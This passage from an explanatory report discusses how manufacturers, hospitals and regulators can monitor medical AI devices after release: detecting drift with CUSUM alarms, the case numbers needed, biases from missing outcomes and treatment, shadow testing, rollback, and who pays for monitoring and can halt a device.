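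Reports can also arrive too late. According to Price, manufacturers submit almost a third of all device reports late, mostly by more than six months. Yet 43% of recalls of AI devices happen within a year of clearance. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report every quarter on drift, stability and changes in how people use a device, which would require manufacturers to measure all three.

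### What a manufacturer or hospital can measure

The signals that arrive soonest are the least direct evidence of harm:

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hours | A change in the right answer to the same input |
| Outputs | Hours | Errors that leave the overall mix of outputs unchanged |
| Overrides by users | Hours or days | Mistakes that users accept |
| Confirmed outcomes | Days to years | Patients whom nobody tests or follows up |

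Inputs are easy to monitor because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes how the manufacturer of a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease could periodically compare new images with those from its clinical validation. This comparison could be part of the surveillance system that the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires.

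However, a change in the inputs may be harmless, as with the new heart test at two Toronto hospitals. A model can also handle an ordinary-looking input badly. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs as an example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the intended use of a car designed for Europe, and a monitor has a good chance of recognising it as unfamiliar. But if the model failed to learn a European sign during training, a monitor that checks only the image may find nothing unusual.

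Changes in output can be just as ambiguous. If a model that normally flags 5% of patients starts to flag 9%, it may have become less accurate, or more patients may be ill.

Overrides show where users disagree with a system, but not where they accept wrong answers, as the quality staff did in Bhandari's example. Babic and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which doctors find a tool useless and ignore it. The manufacturer may never find out unless the software records this.

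### How a CUSUM alarm works

When the right answers are known, a monitor can add up the evidence that a model has got worse. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It starts at zero and changes after each confirmed case:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here wₜ is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the latest result if the model has got worse, and the denominator is its probability if the model hasn't. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h.

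Suppose a model detected 90% of real cases before release, and the manufacturer wants to know if sensitivity falls to 85%, which would raise the miss rate from 10% to 15%. Each missed case adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 to the sum, and each detected case subtracts 0.057, so about seven detections cancel one miss. The sum can't go below zero, so years of good performance before a decline don't delay the alarm.

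A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The figures below are approximate averages, counted in patients who really have the disease:

| Limit h | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,700 | 180 |
| 4 | 5,300 | 260 |

The 90% baseline has to stay fixed. If the software kept recalculating it from recent results, a slow decline could go unnoticed, just as a slow climb fails to trigger the alarm that uses a running average.

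### Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%

A manufacturer could instead collect a set number of cases and test them once. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, it needs

n = [1.645 · √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 · √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05² ≈ 250

In 250 cases, a model with 90% sensitivity would miss about 25 and a model with 85% sensitivity about 38.

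Only patients who have the disease count towards the 250. If 1% of patients have it, the manufacturer needs about 25,000 patients with known outcomes. A hospital that uses the model on 100 patients a day would take 250 days to see that many. If each outcome takes another year to become clear, the manufacturer would have its result 615 days after the fall in sensitivity. By then the hospital would have seen 615 patients with the disease, and the model would have missed about 31 more of them than it would have at 90% sensitivity.

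Combining data from 50 such hospitals cuts the collection time from 250 days to five, but the outcomes still take a year to arrive. Combining the data can also hide local problems. If sensitivity falls to 85% at only one of the 50 hospitals, the combined figure falls from 90% to 89.9%.

Monitoring inputs can reveal a change much sooner. Suppose the share of records that lack a certain blood test rises from 5% to 10%. With the same error rates, detecting the change takes about 150 records, which one hospital produces in less than two days. The hospital would know that something had changed, but not whether patients were worse off.

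### Missing outcomes and successful treatment

Hospitals often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whom the model has flagged. Suppose 200 patients have a disease and the model detects 170 of them, a sensitivity of 85%. If only half of the 30 missed cases ever come to light, the records show 170 detections out of 185 known cases, or 92%. A model that has got worse since release could therefore appear to have improved. To avoid this, the hospital has to test a random sample of the patients whom the model didn't flag. When a disease affects 1% of patients, that means testing many healthy people to find a few missed cases.

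Treatment can distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 patients would deteriorate without early treatment, and a warning model flags 900 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Treatment prevents deterioration in 600 of the flagged patients, so 300 flagged and 100 unflagged patients deteriorate. In the records, the model appears to have caught only 300 of 400 deteriorations, or 75%.

| What changes | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity |
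|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 75% |
| The model gets worse | 85% | 65% |
| Treatment improves and saves 80% of flagged patients | 90% | 64% |

In this example, better treatment sets off the same alarm as a worse model. To tell them apart, the monitoring team needs to know who received treatment because of a warning and how well that treatment works.

### What hospitals and manufacturers do now

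In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance declines. FDA observed that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

FDA received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Patients asked for open reporting and for measures of burdens such as extra visits and tests. Manufacturers mostly opposed new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes several as saying existing quality-system rules already require them to handle complaints and review feedback. Building on those rules would avoid duplication, but complaints are a poor way to detect a fall from 90% to 85%,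 because no doctor sees enough confirmed cases to notice it.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further and suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after release. That conflicts with the evidence from the sepsis models. Its argument that self-updating models may need additional monitoring is better, since these models can get worse even if nothing around them changes.

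The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) supports monitoring but recommends that vendors be responsible for it. It also proposes that problem reports describe a model's stability and any mismatch between its training data and its patients. *Washington Download* (2025), from AMIA, a professional society for health informatics, recommends that institutions share data, which would help with the shortage of confirmed cases.

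Surveys suggest that many hospitals check their models. A study of 2023 data, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had evaluated bias. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that had developed their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

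In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, according to ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated the AI's accuracy and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, Healthcare Dive reports. These figures don't clearly show an improvement on 2023, because the 2023 figure of 61% counted only evaluations that used a hospital's own data. A hospital that checked one model once could answer yes to the 2024 question. Neither survey shows how many hospitals would detect a five-point fall in sensitivity.

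### Automatic detection and correction

In 2024 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, announced the PRECISE-AI programme. It aims to develop software that detects when a clinical AI tool has got worse, finds the cause and corrects it. *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, an article from the business school INSEAD about the 2019 paper, suggests that AI systems might eventually monitor each other.

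Detection is the easier part to automate, at least for inputs and outputs. Software can also respond safely to some problems without changing the model, such as by passing a case to a person instead of answering when the input looks unfamiliar. Confirmed outcomes are harder to automate, because software may have to extract them from doctors' notes. If it misreads 2% of the notes, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% could appear less sensitive, especially when the disease is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the software might wrongly label up to about 200 healthy patients as having it, and any of those the model correctly calls healthy would count as missed cases.

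Automatic correction brings back the risks of learning in use, because an otherwise frozen model that retrains itself whenever an alarm sounds is an adaptive system, even if months pass between changes. The Toronto study that favoured retraining after detected drift used past records, so no patient's care depended on the result. Price writes that the FDA has not authorised any adaptive AI system, which is true only if the definition of AI excludes devices such as the iLet.

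An automatic correction would therefore need its own test before it takes effect. The hospital can't test it on the cases that set off the alarm if the software has already retrained on them. It would need a second set of confirmed cases, which for a rare disease could take as long to collect as the first.

### Running a new version in the shadow of the old one

Shadow deployment can also test an update before anyone relies on it. The new version processes the same cases as the old one, but doctors see only the old version's advice.

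This greatly reduces the expert work needed to compare the versions. In the earlier example, an update corrects 300 errors on 10,000 images but introduces 200 new ones. If the only possible labels are normal and abnormal, the two versions disagree on 500 images, and experts need to examine only those to find out which version is more accurate. The new version is more accurate by one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

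If a model's outputs vary between runs, some disagreements between the old and new versions will not be caused by the update. Two runs of Model B, the X-ray model with an independent 2% chance of error, would disagree on about 390 of the 10,000 images even if the model hadn't changed. Engineers can measure this background disagreement by running the old version twice.

A shadow test can't show how doctors would react to the new version's advice. Doctors also still act on the old version's warnings, so a patient flagged only by the new version gets no early treatment, and nobody learns whether the flag would have helped. To find out, a manufacturer can release the update to a few hospitals first and compare them with the rest.

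### Rolling back

If an update causes harm, the manufacturer can restore the previous version if it has kept the old parameters, the software around them and any settings they depend on. It should rehearse the switch in advance. A rollback can take minutes, but it can't start until someone notices the problem.

Rolling back helps when the update itself caused the problem, but not against drift, because the old version would run under the same changed conditions. In 2020, for example, restoring the previous year's sepsis model would have achieved little.

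Engineers also have to decide how far to roll back an adaptive system. Even if they save its parameters every night, the last good copy could be 615 days old if an error takes that long to detect. Restoring it would discard everything useful the system has learned since. They may also need to correct other records, such as notes a language model saved while it was giving bad advice.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

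Manufacturers usually complete a safety case before release, but its assumptions can stop being true. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a system check whether it meets its safety requirements during use and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. The manufacturer should also decide in advance what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its significance and how to fix the cause.

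Operating data can support or undermine a specific claim. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a component fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and the component has now had 10,000 uses in conditions like those the claim covers. With four failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.92 in 1,000, which supports the claim. With five, the bound is 1.05 in 1,000, and the data no longer support the claim at that level of confidence. The calculation relies on the same assumptions as the 3/n rule.

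Some researchers want to update confidence in a system while it runs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. Its emergency brake depends on a neural network that detects objects. Their method estimates how likely the network is to work correctly in current conditions, using what engineers know about the network and live measurements of fog, rain, light and speed. If the estimate falls, the car could slow down or stop.

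Unlike a count of past failures, this can prevent harm. But the estimate depends on the hazards and probabilities that engineers included before release. If the network often missed people in an unusual kind of clothing, and nobody had included clothing in the calculation, the estimate would stay high. A live confidence score is therefore based largely on earlier testing and can't replace it.

### Where monitoring can and can't replace earlier evidence

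Monitoring can replace some testing when errors are frequent, soon visible and easy to reverse. In vial inspection, for example, staff can re-examine the vials that a classifier rejects. If false rejects double from 2% to 4% of good vials, inspecting about 400 good vials is enough to detect the change, which takes a few minutes on a fast production line. The factory can put the good vials back and return to the old software, so a regulator could reasonably accept less evidence about false rejects before release.

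The same classifier can also accept a defective vial, which then leaves the factory. Nobody sees that error unless staff re-examine a sample of the accepted vials, and the defective vial may reach a patient first. The manufacturer needs stronger evidence about this kind of error before the classifier is released, even though the model and the images are the same.

Rare deaths are much harder to detect through monitoring. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 patients with a condition die anyway, and a faulty model causes one more death per 100,000. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 62 million patients. Counting deaths in tests before release would be no better at finding such a small effect. Evidence of safety has to come from design features, such as a limit on the dose or an independent check.

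Some failures are too severe to accept, even if they are easy to notice. An aircraft manufacturer would notice a crash immediately, but only after people had died. A manufacturer can still learn from near misses, for example by tracking how often a safety monitor has to switch from a learned controller to a backup, if the backup is good enough to make each switch harmless.

The iLet falls between these cases. Its sensor soon reveals a wrong dose, but the iLet can't take the dose back, so monitoring could not replace the trial.

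A manufacturer can also limit harm by releasing a product gradually. If a device goes to 1,000 patients before it goes to a million, a fault that appears early affects fewer people. But if none of those 1,000 patients has a certain injury, the manufacturer can rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, so a gradual release provides little evidence about rarer injuries.

### Who pays, and who can order a halt?

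Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can easily monitor a device alone. The manufacturer can compare data from many hospitals and knows how the model works, but the hospital's records show which patients later became ill. The American Hospital Association points out that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for this work.

Insurers rarely pay for monitoring, according to Price, who cites an estimate of $90,000 for validating one kidney model and fitting it into a hospital's work. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals report how well it performs. If regulators let a manufacturer test less before release, there is a good case for making the manufacturer fund the monitoring, because it keeps the savings. Regulators would have to make this a condition of sale, since a company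 has less reason to look for faults once its product is earning money.

Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. A hospital can switch off its own copy, and a manufacturer can withdraw a version everywhere. FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, but a slow fall in sensitivity may not meet that standard until many patients have been affected. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* compares the problem with drug safety, where monitoring continues after approval and can lead to a recall or withdrawal.

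Halting a device at every alarm would mean stopping it for false alarms too. If 1,000 hospitals each have one confirmed case a day and use a CUSUM limit of 3, together they will get about four false alarms a week. A sensible plan would name a person who must investigate each alarm within a fixed time and who can stop the device without the manufacturer's consent. Immediate dangers need an automatic stop, because nobody could respond quickly enough.

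Stopping a device is safe only if people can work without it. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because a model reads most of its X-rays may have nobody to read them when monitoring finds a fault and the model has to be stopped.
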